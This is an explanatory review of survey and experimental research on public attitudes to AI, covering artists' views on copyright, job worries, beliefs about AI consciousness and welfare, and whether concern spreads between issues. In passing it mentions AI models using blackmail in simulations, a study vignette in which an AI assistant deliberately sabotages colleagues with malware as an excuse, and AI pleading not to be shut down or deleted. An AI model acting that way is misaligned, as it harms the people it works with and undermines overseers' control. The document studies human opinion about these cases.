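Artists can apparently think AI is bad for their income and good for their art. Of the artists surveyed, 62% agreed that AI art models threaten art workers, 45% agreed that the models are a positive development for art, and 22% agreed with both. About 28% would have agreed with both if the two opinions were unrelated. The correlation between them was only about -0.24.

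Artists were 11 percentage points more likely than the public in the 2022 survey to see a threat to artists' work, but also 9 points more likely to view AI art favorably. Having a stake doesn't seem to have turned artists against AI art in general, though the comparison is rough because the two groups answered different questions at different times.

Artists agreed most that companies should have to disclose in detail which art they train on (80%). They disagreed about payment, with about 37% wanting some form of it, such as a flat fee or a share of the profits, and 51% choosing an option without any.

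Only part of this second group cared about who profited from their art, although Lovato and colleagues describe the whole group that way. About 29% of all the artists wanted no money for themselves but objected to companies or anyone else profiting. Another 22% would have given their work away even if others profited.

The 29% objected to other people gaining from their work, so any test that treats a stake as money is hard to apply to them. Their objection may be about fairness, or it may reflect distrust of companies. If it reflects distrust, their view of copyright fits the shared-cause account better than the specific-harm account.

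### Giving people a stake

Surveys of artists can't show that having a stake changed their views, because people who become artists may already have thought differently from others. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles (2025), in *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, avoided part of this problem by creating a financial stake. They held an online exhibition of AI-generated images with 432 US participants and paid $25 to the makers of each of the ten best-rated images.

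First, 95 "creators" used an image generator to make a picture and rated it. The researchers then recruited 337 evaluators to judge the creators' pictures. They randomly assigned about half of the evaluators to enter a picture of their own in the contest first, which gave them a stake in the outcome.

Having a stake had a large effect on how people rated quality. On a scale from 0 to 10, creators rated their own pictures 2.0 points higher than evaluators without a stake did. Evaluators who had entered the contest rated their own pictures 1.6 points higher than other people's.

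But having a stake had little effect on views about rights. More than 60% of participants thought that the person who used the AI should have the right to display and copy the picture. About half gave these rights to the artists whose work had trained the model, and a third gave commercial rights to the company that developed it. Creators were no more likely than other participants to favor rights for users like themselves.

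The one exception was that creators were less willing than evaluators without a stake to let the training artists sell copies. Their odds of allowing it were about half as high, so if 50% of those evaluators allowed it, about 33% of creators would. This is consistent with self-interest, but the result was borderline, and the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to be creators.

Self-interest may have affected participants' ratings more than their views on rights because only the ratings determined who got paid. Participants also had little at stake, since they spent an average of about six minutes making a picture. An illustrator who depends on the income might respond very differently. Participants were also using AI themselves, whereas the public argument is mostly about the artists whose work is used to train it.

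### When a human does the copying

If people objected to AI training only because of copyright, they should object just as much when a human copies. Avery and Schuster tested this in *AI Artists on the Stand*, in July 2023, with 397 US residents recruited through an online platform. Participants read about a company that wanted a marketing image in the style of a painter named Jessica Cassatt. In one version the company hired a freelance designer, and in the other it used an AI art generator. In both, the designer or generator drew on a broad knowledge of art that included Cassatt's paintings, and Cassatt sued.

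Both groups saw the same pairs of images and read that copyright doesn't protect an artist's style. They rated their agreement with several statements on a scale from 0 to 6.

| Statement | Human designer | AI generator |
|---|---|---|
| The two works are substantially similar | 2.60 | 3.32 |
| If I were the artist, I would sue | 2.50 | 3.36 |
| If I were on the jury, I would find infringement | 2.35 | 3.20 |
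| It was ethical to create the new image | 2.88 | 2.12 |
| Using the image was a fair business practice | 2.91 | 2.05 |

The midpoint of the scale is 3, so the average participant leaned against finding infringement by the human and slightly toward finding it by the AI. A second study in October 2023, about a small business, had a similar result (1.95 compared with 2.77). *The AI Penalty* (Lee and Moshirnia, 2024) also found that when people in a simulated lawsuit read that AI had made the work, they were more likely to find infringement and less likely to accept a defense of fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission.

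"Substantially similar" is the legal test for infringement. Avery and Schuster also asked how much the images looked alike, and the two groups' answers to that question didn't differ significantly. People seem to have noticed about the same resemblance but judged it more harshly when AI was responsible.

That harshness could come from dislike of AI, but the company also paid a designer in one story and replaced the designer with software in the other. Anyone who thought the company should have hired a person had a specific reason to side against it. Participants also thought the AI's image took much less effort, and many people think it unfair to profit from copying without much work. A cleaner experiment would have the company pay the same designer in both versions and change only whether the designer used AI.

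*Is AI-assisted Creativity an "Original Sin"?* (Kamper, Lin and Holyoak, 2025) came closer to that design and found that AI made hardly any difference. Kamper, Lin and Holyoak told 235 university students in one study and 119 in another about a digital artist named Alex, who made an image either by hand or with AI and then reworked it by hand. The students rated how far the second image transformed the first and how much creativity it involved. In the first study, the amount of reworking accounted for 81% of the variance in ratings of transformation, while whether the first image was made by hand or with AI had no significant effect.

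A general dislike of AI should have lowered Alex's ratings too. But the specific objections to the company's AI image didn't apply, because Alex copied nobody else's work and put no designer out of a job. The question was also narrower, and judging how much two pictures differ leaves less room for feeling than deciding a lawsuit.

In an experiment described in Scientific American, participants had to match Impressionist paintings, some of them AI-generated, with words such as "good" and "bad" so quickly that they had little time to think. They showed no strong automatic tendency to see AI art as better or worse than human art. This also suggests that the harsher verdicts in the lawsuit experiments may come more from ideas about effort and fairness than from a gut reaction.

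Avery and Schuster also come closest to measuring what people stand to lose. They combined the three legal questions into one score and adjusted for age, gender, race, and familiarity with art and with AI. People who used AI scored 0.85 higher, and each additional point of familiarity with art was associated with a score 0.12 higher. Their published statistics imply that AI use accounted for about 5% of the variance that the other variables left unexplained, and familiarity with art for about 1%. But people can be familiar with art, for example by often visiting museums, without having any income to lose. The analysis also didn't include overall attitude to AI, so it can't show how much of the 5% came from disliking the technology.

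These experiments also compared different groups of people, so they can't show whether any one person has a double standard. Researchers could test this by asking people who oppose training AI on paintings whether an art student may learn by copying the same paintings.

### Fear for one's own job and for the economy

People can expect AI to destroy jobs without fearing for their own. In a February poll by YouGov (2026), most Americans said AI would reduce the number of jobs available. A retired teacher may agree because she is thinking of her grandchildren. In the Clearer Thinking survey, too, more participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society than about its effects on their own lives. Testing whether views depend on personal stake therefore requires asking people about their own jobs.

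Answering this question also requires a measure of what people stand to lose that doesn't depend on their feelings. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that people who see AI as a threat to employment tend to have more negative attitudes to it. But people's attitudes to AI may also affect how threatened they feel, whatever their actual risk. A roofer who dislikes AI, for example, may feel threatened even if it can't do his work. Researchers can avoid this problem by using occupational exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do, based on the tasks involved.

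Fear for one's own job seems partly to reflect general worry. The survey by Palm and colleagues asked people to imagine that AI threatened their own job. This was one of the eight concerns that tended to go together, so people who feared for their own job probably also tended to fear dangers unrelated to their work, such as scams.

People who use AI at work every day presumably have tasks it can do, so use at work is a rough sign of how exposed their jobs are. Yet daily users in Anthropic's survey were less worried than non-users about job losses, and also about people becoming unable to think for themselves. The gap was 16 points on both issues, although the second comparison was with people who never used AI at work. Because the gap was no larger for jobs than for an issue unrelated to employment, it looks more like a difference in general outlook than an effect of what people stand to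 lose.

However, people who like AI are more likely to start using it. And people who have lost a job to AI no longer use it at that job, so the survey would miss some of those with the most reason to worry. Following the same workers over time, including those who are laid off, would help with both problems.

### What workers stand to lose

Even a good measure of occupational exposure would miss part of the stake, because people value their jobs for different reasons. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from his employer Google DeepMind. He sorted workers by what mainly motivated them:

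- A third had an intrinsic motive, such as a sense of purpose.
- 26% worked mainly for pay and benefits.
- 23% valued the community at work.
- 17% valued the status their job gave them.

These motives were spread fairly evenly across incomes and occupations. Two bookkeepers may be equally exposed to AI, but one would lose only a salary and the other would also lose her main source of company.

Jacobs asked people how much guaranteed income they would need to leave their jobs. Most would leave for their full salary, but 20% would stay even if offered 120% of it. The more likely workers thought AI was to automate their job, the less they would accept, by about two to four percentage points of salary per standard deviation of perceived threat. They may have valued a job less once they expected to lose it. Jacobs notes that pessimism could also explain the link, by leading people both to expect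 automation and to settle for less.

Workers' motives were also related to their political views. Those motivated by pay supported redistribution most and had the most negative view of AI's effect on politics. But among the other workers, pessimism about politics and the belief that the system is "rigged" rose more steeply with the expectation that AI would harm jobs in their own industry.

A general dislike of AI alone would not easily explain why the link depends on what people get from their work. The pattern fits the specific-harm account better, if harm includes losing purpose, companionship or status as well as pay. But Jacobs measured the harm workers expected, and some may have expected it because they already disliked AI or distrusted institutions.

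The Clearer Thinking results put a rough limit on how much of the variation in people's concerns a personal stake could explain. The general factor accounts for 48% of the variance in a typical concern. If noise made up another 30%, that would leave 22% for everything specific to the issue, including a personal stake. A stake that half of adults shared, and that raised their worry about jobs alone by one standard deviation, would account for nearly all of that 22%. Far fewer adults are artists, so being one would account for only about a tenth of it, even with the same effect on worry about copyright. Measuring these effects would require a survey that recorded people's occupations and overall attitude to AI, and also asked about their own jobs, copyright and an issue on which they had nothing to lose.

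## Do views on AI consciousness fit the pattern?

Views on AI consciousness only partly fit the general-feeling account. People who like AI tend to want it treated well, and people who fear it tend not to. But whether people think AI is conscious seems to depend less on how they feel about it. In the Clearer Thinking survey, people who worried more about other AI harms also worried more that AI could suffer.

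### What would dislike of AI predict?

On most issues, it is clear how disliking AI should affect people's answers. It should make them more likely to expect job losses, for example. On consciousness, dislike could work either way. Someone who can't stand chatbots might insist that they are just software, because she doesn't want to grant them anything. Or she might suspect that they are conscious and find that the creepiest thing about them. If both answers count as signs of dislike, no survey result on consciousness could contradict the general-feeling account, so its proponents have to say in advance which answer they expect.

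Polls also tend to mix three questions: whether AI is or could be conscious, whether its suffering would matter, and whether anyone should build conscious AI. A person's answer to one need not predict their answers to the others. One person may want a ban on conscious AI because it could turn on its makers, and another because it could suffer, so support for a ban can reflect either fear of AI or sympathy for it.

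### The AIMS surveys

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS) covers all three questions. "Sentient" means able to have good or bad experiences. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that wants people to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings, has run the survey five times since 2021, each time with a new, nationally representative sample of 1,099 to 1,344 US adults.

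The latest figures, from November 2026, come from the Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) and Gault's *Americans Don't Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (2026).

| View | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Some current AI is sentient | 18% | 17% |
| Sentient AI deserves respect | 75% | 64% |
| Welfare standards should protect sentient AI | 59% | 51% |
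| Sentient AI belongs in the "moral circle" | 48% | 37% |
| Sentient AI will be harmful to people | 69% | 82% |
| There should be a global ban on developing sentient AI | 58% | 69% |

In the survey's reports, the percentages for agreement leave out people with no opinion, so the shares of all adults are somewhat lower.

Fear rose as moral concern fell, which fits the idea that dislike makes people less willing to grant AI anything. Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the institute, described people's response as a "strong negative gut reaction". But the share who think some AI is already sentient barely changed, so the growing fear doesn't seem to have affected that belief.

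Each wave surveyed different people, so these trends can't show whether the people who became more afraid were the ones who stopped caring. Another possible explanation is that more people now know AI as office software, which makes the idea of respecting it seem odd. More people saw emotions and feelings in AI in 2023 than in 2021, but the level had fallen back by 2026.

Many people also combine fear of sentient AI with moral concern for it. If almost everyone gave an opinion on both questions, at least 46% must think that sentient AI will be harmful and that it deserves respect (82% + 64% - 100%).

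### Two clusters of opinion

Better evidence about individuals comes from a one-time supplement to AIMS, which asked 1,099 US adults about AI risk and AI welfare between May and July 2023. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, combined related questions into scores and found that most of the scores fell into two clusters:

- The risk cluster included fear of human extinction, a sense that AI may harm oneself and others, and support for bans on sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids.
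- The moral cluster included concern for how people treat AI, a tendency to see a mind in large language models (the systems behind chatbots), trust in AI, and positive emotions such as admiration and excitement.

Scores within each cluster correlated positively, and scores in different clusters negatively. People who liked AI more therefore tended to show more moral concern for it, while people who feared it more tended to show less. This suggests that, if attitudes to AI follow a general feeling, people who dislike AI should tend to deny that it has a mind or deserves good treatment.

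Acquiescence can't explain the negative correlations. Both clusters consist largely of statements to agree with, so someone who tends to agree with any statement would score high on both. This tendency probably makes the measured opposition between the clusters weaker than the real one.

The result for seeing a mind in AI is less convincing, because the score covered 14 capacities and only two were about feelings or emotions. Others included being friendly with humans and maintaining goals that are safe for humans. Someone who thinks chatbots have safe goals would see less danger in them, whatever they think about consciousness. In Pauketat and colleagues' factor analysis of the 14 capacities, a one-factor model fit poorly (RMSEA 0.17), but a three-factor model fit well (0.06). One factor was mostly for reasoning and friendliness, one was for having goals and seeking power, and one was for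 feelings. Comparing fear of AI with the feelings factor alone would be a better test.

In the 2026 survey, 85% of Americans agreed that AI should be subservient to humans. This view had no clear link to either fear or moral concern. People who like AI and people who fear it may both want humans in charge.

### Why worry about AI suffering goes with other worries

The Clearer Thinking survey seems to contradict the AIMS supplement's finding that people who fear AI more tend to have less moral concern for it. AI suffering was the only one of the survey's 16 concerns to average below "somewhat concerned", but people who worried more about it also tended to worry more about each of the other 15.

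One likely reason is that a high rating on Clearer Thinking's scale expresses alarm, while agreeing in AIMS that AI deserves respect expresses a favorable view of AI. The same opinions could therefore produce opposite correlations in the two surveys, as in this example with ratings from 0 to 10.

| | Worry that AI will destroy jobs | Worry that AI could suffer | Agreement that AI deserves legal protection |
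|---|---|---|---|
| Gus | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Hana | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Ivan | 3 | 2 | 6 |

Gus dislikes AI and sees the possibility that it might suffer as one more reason not to build it, but he doesn't want machines to have legal protection. Ivan enjoys using AI and would happily give it some protection, but he assumes it is doing fine. Worry about jobs has a correlation of 1 with worry about AI suffering and -1 with support for protection.

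Ratings of concern also depend on how likely people think the harm is. Travis M. suggests that the average may be low because people think AI suffering is improbable or impossible, or because they don't think AI deserves moral consideration even if it suffers. Both explanations are plausible. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that in the 2024 AIMS wave, only 35% said that sentient AI was possible, while 25% said it wasn't and 40% weren't sure. Some statements in the AIMS supplement set likelihood aside by beginning "If a large language model develops the capacity to suffer". Someone who thinks this will never happen could agree that the suffering would matter and still not be concerned about it.

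A habit of giving high ratings could also have turned a negative correlation positive in the Clearer Thinking survey. If the habit makes up the same share of the variance in two answers, then:

measured correlation = share + (1 - share) × real correlation

Suppose the real correlation between worry about suffering and another worry is -0.2. A habit of giving high ratings would have to account for 29% of the variance to raise the correlation to 0.15, roughly the lowest value consistent with Clearer Thinking's significance levels. That is below the highest of the earlier ceilings on acquiescence (36%) but above the other two (20% and 16%). The habit would have to account for 57% to raise the correlation to the survey's average of 0.48, which is above all three ceilings. So this habit could explain a weak positive correlation, but probably not a strong one.

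Differences between samples might matter too, since Clearer Thinking recruited people through an online platform. In 2024, the AIMS researchers surveyed both a nationally representative sample and people on another online platform, Prolific. The Prolific sample showed less moral concern for AI and felt less threatened by it. Differences in age, income and other characteristics didn't reliably explain the gap. The representative sample may have been more inclined to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. If so, the negative correlations in the supplement, which used similar panels, are more notable.

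A survey could settle the conflict by asking the same people how worried they are about AI suffering, how likely they think it is, and whether AI that could suffer should be protected.

### Who thinks chatbots are conscious?

Estimates of how many people think current AI is conscious vary widely. The psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming asked 300 US adults whether ChatGPT could have the capacity for consciousness. According to the University of Waterloo, two-thirds attributed at least some consciousness to it. That is about four times the share in AIMS who say that some AI is sentient. Much of the gap probably comes from the answer options. Someone who sees a small chance that AI has a faint inner life could choose a low rating on a graded scale, but would probably answer "no" or "not sure" in AIMS.

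People can also express doubt as a probability. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers how likely it was that AI had "subjective experience", defined as perceiving or feeling from a single point of view (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025).

| Median estimate | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| AI has subjective experience now (2024) | 5% | 1% |
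| It will by 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| It will by 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| It never will | 25% | 10% |

Overall, AI researchers and the public didn't differ significantly in their forecasts of when AI would have subjective experience, although the public thought it significantly more likely that this would never happen. People who choose to work on AI probably like it more than most people do, so if the forecasts mainly reflected how much people like AI, the researchers' forecasts should have been much earlier.

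Colombatto and Fleming also found that people who used ChatGPT more were more likely to attribute consciousness to it. Heavier users of AI also tend to be more hopeful about it, so this fits the link between liking AI and seeing a mind in it. Colombatto interprets the results as showing that conversation alone can persuade people that a chatbot has a mind, but people who already sense a mind in it may enjoy talking to it more. The AIMS trend is also evidence against a strong effect of use, because the share of people who see feelings in AI has fallen since 2023 while AI use has grown enormously.

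### Should anyone build it?

The public is more cautious than researchers about building conscious AI. Dreksler and colleagues found that 41% of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, and 31% disagreed. Among researchers, 17% agreed and 59% disagreed. Most of the public (59%) thought such AI would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without subjective experience. Fear of conscious AI is therefore common, even though few people think it exists yet.

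Support for a government ban was lower, with 31% of the public in favor and 41% against. In AIMS, 66% supported a global ban later the same year. AIMS left out people with no opinion, but that can't explain the whole difference. Among those who took a side in Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 43% supported a government ban and 57% thought developers should never build such AI. The surveys also worded their questions differently, and opinions on an issue this unfamiliar may depend heavily on the wording.

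The public was more fearful of AI than the researchers but also more generous to it on one point. If AI had subjective experience, 49% of the public thought it should have "computing rights" such as maintenance and access to energy, compared with 35% of the researchers. This is the reverse of the pattern among individuals in the AIMS supplement. The two groups differ in many other ways, so this doesn't contradict the individual results, but it does show that fear and generosity can go together.

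### Thanking an assistant and shutting it down

People approve of being polite to AI and also of shutting it down or deleting it. In the study by Eriksson and colleagues, participants rated thanking an AI assistant the most acceptable of the 100 applications. Shutting down an organization's AI that claims to be conscious and asks to continue existing scored 5.24 out of 7. Deleting a personal AI companion that says it has feelings and asks not to be "killed" scored 4.75. Both scores are above the neutral point of 4.

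The two views are compatible, although Eriksson and colleagues call the combination a paradox. Many people thank a chatbot out of habit and can still doubt its claim to be conscious. The study can't show how many people hold both views. Participants rated either personal or organizational applications, so nobody rated both thanking an assistant and the organization's shutdown. Each participant saw only 12 of 50 applications, so about 16 people would have rated both thanking an assistant and deleting a companion.

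Objections to mistreating AI aren't always about the AI either. Forcing a system past its safety limits scored 1.61, and 93% called it risky. But the five qualities participants could tick did not include harm to the AI, so anyone who objected on its behalf could not say so.

The errors in the formula that Eriksson and colleagues fitted to the treatment of AI hint at what the five qualities miss. The formula predicts a score of about 3.9 for being consistently rude to a voice assistant, but people judged this more harshly, at 2.82. It predicts about 4.3 for the organization's shutdown of the AI, but people judged this more leniently, at 5.24. People seem to care about manners beyond any risk or dishonesty, but not much about an AI's wish to continue existing. They may disapprove of rudeness because they believe decent people aren't rude, rather than out of concern for the assistant.

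### How much of this is feeling?

Positive emotions are among the best predictors of moral concern for AI, but so are beliefs about what can have a mind. *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* (Pauketat and Anthis, 2022) tested many predictors in a survey of 300 Americans. Besides positive emotions, the strongest were identifying as a science fiction fan, prejudice against AI because it isn't biological, and a belief that technological objects can have something like a soul. The study also tested perceived threat, which wasn't among the strongest predictors. Moral concern may therefore depend more on liking AI than on not fearing it.

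Beliefs about consciousness can also shape people's reactions to AI, rather than just express them. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran experiments that described an AI as sentient, autonomous, both or neither. Describing the AI as sentient changed people's reactions more, on average, than describing it as autonomous, and also made it seem more autonomous.

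The general-feeling account therefore best explains views on how people should treat AI, since people who like AI also tend to show moral concern for it. People who fear AI tend to support a ban, while beliefs about whether AI is conscious seem mostly separate from these feelings. Researchers measuring general feeling about AI would have to count support for AI welfare as a sign of liking AI and worry about AI suffering as a sign of disliking it, even though both concern the same possible harm.

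## When people learn of one AI harm, do their other views change?

Learning about one AI harm can make people more negative about AI in other respects. But these other views usually change much less than their view of the harm itself, and several experiments found no clear change in them. There is stronger evidence that a bad impression of one AI system carries over to other systems than that worry about one issue carries over to others.

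### Why correlations can't settle it

Suppose a woman worries about both AI's energy use and its effect on jobs. Her worry about energy may have turned her against AI, so that she now expects layoffs too. She may have already disliked AI and picked up both worries as a result. Or she may read a newspaper that often covers both subjects. A survey would find the same correlation between the two worries in all three cases, however many people it included.

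A better test is an experiment in which researchers give a random half of participants information about one harm, such as energy use, and then ask everyone about an issue the information doesn't bear on, such as jobs. If the informed group's views on jobs are more negative, that favors the general-feeling account over the specific-harm account, unless the information also affected something wider, such as trust in companies. Random assignment should also make acquiescence about equally common in both groups, so it shouldn't bias the comparison.

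If both views use the same scale, a simple ratio measures the spillover:

spillover ratio = change in the unrelated view / change in the view the information was about

A ratio of 0 means no spillover. A ratio near 1 would fit the strictest general-feeling account, in which the information changes every opinion only by changing how people feel about AI.

It is hard to find an issue to which the information is irrelevant. The Oregon experiment on nuclear power and the experiment with tweets about AI art each measured several views of a single technology, so people could have reasoned from one view to another.

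### Reading about energy use

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran the closest thing to this test, an experiment on AI's energy use reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They analyzed answers from 2,142 US adults recruited through Prolific. Some participants read a short negative text warning that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Others read a positive text about how AI could cut energy use in buildings, and a control group read nothing. All three groups then rated AI's expected impact on four things from -100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

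The table shows how each text changed the average rating, compared with the control group. Changes in bold were statistically significant in the main analysis.

| Expected impact of AI on | Negative text | Positive text |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | **-29.4** | **+20.5** |
| Humanity | **-10.5** | +1.8 |
| The participant's own life | **-5.7** | +3.3 |
| The participant's own work | **-5.7** | -2.3 |

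The negative text gives a spillover ratio of about 0.36 for humanity and 0.2 for work. The humanity result is more reliable, but it is weaker evidence of a general feeling. Someone who learns that AI uses a lot of electricity has good reason to think it is worse for humanity, because of climate change.

Energy use has much less to do with whether AI will help or hurt someone's own work, so people's rating of that effect is the better test of whether their other views change. The change in this rating was barely significant, and it stopped being significant when Brodeur and colleagues left out their control variables or followed their preregistered plan exactly. Even taken at face value, the result suggests that about four-fifths of the change in views on the environment was specific to the environment.

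The positive text didn't clearly affect any of the three broader ratings, but this may not mean that bad news affects people's other views more than good news does. The negative text was about AI such as ChatGPT, while the positive one was about technology for buildings. The positive text also had a smaller effect on views of the environment, so its effect on other views would probably be smaller too. With the same ratio of 0.36, it would have raised the rating for humanity by about 7 points, which is within the result's margin of error.

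People who read the positive text said they were more likely to buy a chatbot subscription (by 8 points), although the text had nothing to do with chatbots. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people treat different AI technologies as one category. That would fit the general-feeling account, but the same text had no effect on how much people planned to use chatbots. The study also measured more than a dozen outcomes, so the subscription result could easily be due to chance.

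### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

Some critics argue that warnings about human extinction distract the public from harms that AI is already causing. The general-feeling account predicts the opposite. If fear of extinction makes people feel worse about AI, they should also worry more about bias and misinformation. The specific-harm account predicts no change in their worry about those harms.

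*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the distraction argument in three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024. The experiments had 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants, all from the United States except 1,500 British people in the second. Some participants saw five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none.

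As intended, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, but only slightly, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The next table shows how the same headlines affected views of immediate harms. Only the change in bold was significant after adjustment for the large number of hypotheses.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
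|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | **+0.18** | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | – | -0.42 | +0.11 |

There was no consistent sign of distraction. The only negative result, for impact in the second study, narrowly missed statistical significance and didn't recur in the third. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes concluded only that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" take attention away from present problems.

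The distraction argument predicts less worry about immediate harms, the general-feeling account predicts more, and the specific-harm account predicts no change. Finding no reliable change therefore fits the specific-harm account and counts against the distraction argument, but it is not evidence of the spillover that the general-feeling account predicts.

This result isn't strong evidence against spillover either, because the headlines changed views of existential risk so little. On the ten-point capability scale in the third study, the effect was 0.31 and was not significant after adjustment. If views of immediate harms changed half as much, they would move by only about 0.15. Based on the published statistics, the true change in likelihood could be anywhere from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.3, so the study couldn't distinguish a moderate spillover from none.

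Distraction and spillover could also cancel each other out. Reading about extinction might make someone feel worse about AI in general, and so think deepfakes more likely, but also make deepfakes seem trivial by comparison. The second study's results fit this pattern, with perceived likelihood rising and perceived impact falling, but the third study didn't replicate them.

The increase in the first study, with a ratio of about 0.64, is the best sign of spillover here. But the increase was in perceived capability, and headlines about AI destroying humanity imply that AI is powerful. Readers could conclude that AI must also be good at producing misinformation, even if they liked it no less than before. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about AI's capability to bring benefits, which could distinguish these explanations. Those ratings should rise if the headlines made AI seem more powerful and fall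 if they made people dislike it.

### A longer warning

A longer text had a larger effect on overall views. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 people several pages of excerpts on AI's dangers, including an interview with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and an account of AI models using blackmail in simulations. Another 718 people read neutral explanations of AI. The experiment mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions, and found little sign that it does.

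After reading the warnings, people rated AI's impact on society 0.40 points lower on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32. Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, and the questions about safety testing changed in between. But the neutral groups can serve as a rough control, and their ratings rose slightly on both measures.

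Views on whether AI will replace human workers do not seem to have changed. The combined score was 0.20 both before and after the warnings, and the statistical analysis favored no change by about seven to one. At first sight this is good evidence for the specific-harm account, since the warnings changed opinion on safety but not on work.

The combined score is a poor test, though, because it adds up answers that dislike of AI should push in opposite directions. Dislike should make people less likely to prefer an AI doctor or teacher, but more likely to expect AI to put human experts out of a job. The separate results followed this pattern, with preference for AI doctors falling by 6 percentage points and for AI teachers by 4, while the share expecting experts to lose their jobs rose by 9. The sample was too small for any of these changes to be conclusive, but together they fit a general feeling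 at least as well as they fit no change.

Which harm people learn about may also matter. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue from message tests with 1,063 people that concern about AI rises when messages focus on nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They work for campaign and policy groups that want to mobilize the public. A rise in overall concern also doesn't show whether a message about jobs changed anyone's mind about another issue, such as copyright.

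### One bad chatbot

Spillover between AI systems is easier to demonstrate. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments in which US adults read about an assistant, either an AI or a human, in an office with an important deadline. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted everyone's work and got colleagues into trouble. In the other, the assistant downloaded ordinary software and did the job.

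Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others like it were to behave immorally in various ways. The first experiment (720 people) asked about chatbot assistants or human assistants in general. The second (684 people) named the assistant Ezal and asked about all AIs and all humans.

| Group rated | After ordinary behavior | After sabotage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
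| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| All AIs | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| All humans | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

One AI's sabotage made people think worse of AIs in general by about 0.8 standard deviations, which is a large effect for a short story. Ratings of Ezal, the AI in the story, changed by 2.79 points, so the spillover ratio was about 0.4. One human's sabotage made people think worse of human assistants but not of humanity. In the first experiment, the difference between chatbot and human assistants was not statistically significant.

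Manoli and colleagues call the result for all AIs and all humans a double standard. They attribute it to people seeing AIs as much alike and humans as varied. Earlier research that they describe fits this. In 13 experiments with over 3,000 participants, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) found that an AI's mistake in a government welfare program damaged the reputation of other AIs more than a human's mistake damaged that of other humans.

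But treating the two cases differently can be reasonable. Most people have met thousands of humans, so they learn little from one more. They know few AI systems, and many chatbots run on the same few models. After reading about the sabotage, people still thought AIs were less likely than humans to behave immorally (3.61 compared with 4.15).

A passing bad mood is unlikely to explain the results, because it should have lowered participants' ratings of humans as well as AIs. In the second experiment, everyone rated both, and the results held when the researchers accounted for both sets of ratings.

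Still, these experiments mostly tested whether people generalize within one kind of harm, AI misconduct. Such generalizing is consistent with the specific-harm account, because someone who judges AI on its risks should think misconduct more likely after hearing of a case.

The researchers asked whether AIs deserve moral concern, such as being treated with respect, which was the closest they came to testing a separate issue. Ratings of all AIs on this measure were 0.63 points lower after the sabotage, or nearly half a standard deviation. This fits the link between disliking AI and caring less about its welfare, although people also tend to withhold sympathy from humans who behave badly. A stronger test would ask about AI art or medical scans after the office story.

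### Correcting a belief and trying AI out

All of these experiments gave people new information, but none tried to correct a mistaken belief or had people use AI. Testing both approaches would be useful, because companies and governments that want to win over opponents are likely to try them.

Suppose the man who complains about AI's water use learns that the figures he has seen are exaggerated. The specific-harm account predicts that he will worry less about water and as much as before about everything else. If his complaint expressed a dislike of AI, he may reject the new figures, or accept them and still feel the same about AI. Under either account, then, a correction can leave his other worries unchanged. The most informative result would be if it also made him less worried about jobs or extinction.

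Abel and Kalra (2026) registered a trial, *Perceptions of AI and the Environment*, that comes close to testing this. They planned to tell some of 1,400 US participants about local problems such as water shortages linked to data centers, and others how much energy different AI tasks use. The outcomes they planned to measure include overall attitudes to AI and whether participants use AI in a task during the study. The registry entry lists no results. Participants' use of AI would be stronger evidence than a rating, but a measure of overall attitudes can't show which specific concerns changed.

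The best available evidence on hands-on use is still correlational. In the Hungarian study, people who used AI more were much more hopeful about it but only slightly less fearful. An experiment could give a random half of a group of non-users a chatbot for a month, then ask both halves about its usefulness, job losses and extinction. If use improves a general feeling, all three answers should become more favorable. If people only learn that the chatbot is useful, their fear of extinction should not change.

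### Minutes later, in the same survey

Every experiment with results here measured opinions in the same session as the reading. A text that made people uneasy about AI for only ten minutes would therefore produce spillover in the data without affecting how they vote. Brodeur and colleagues and Manoli and colleagues call for tests of how long the effects last. The experiments could also underestimate spillover, since participants read one text while the public sees years of news, and small effects might add up with repetition.

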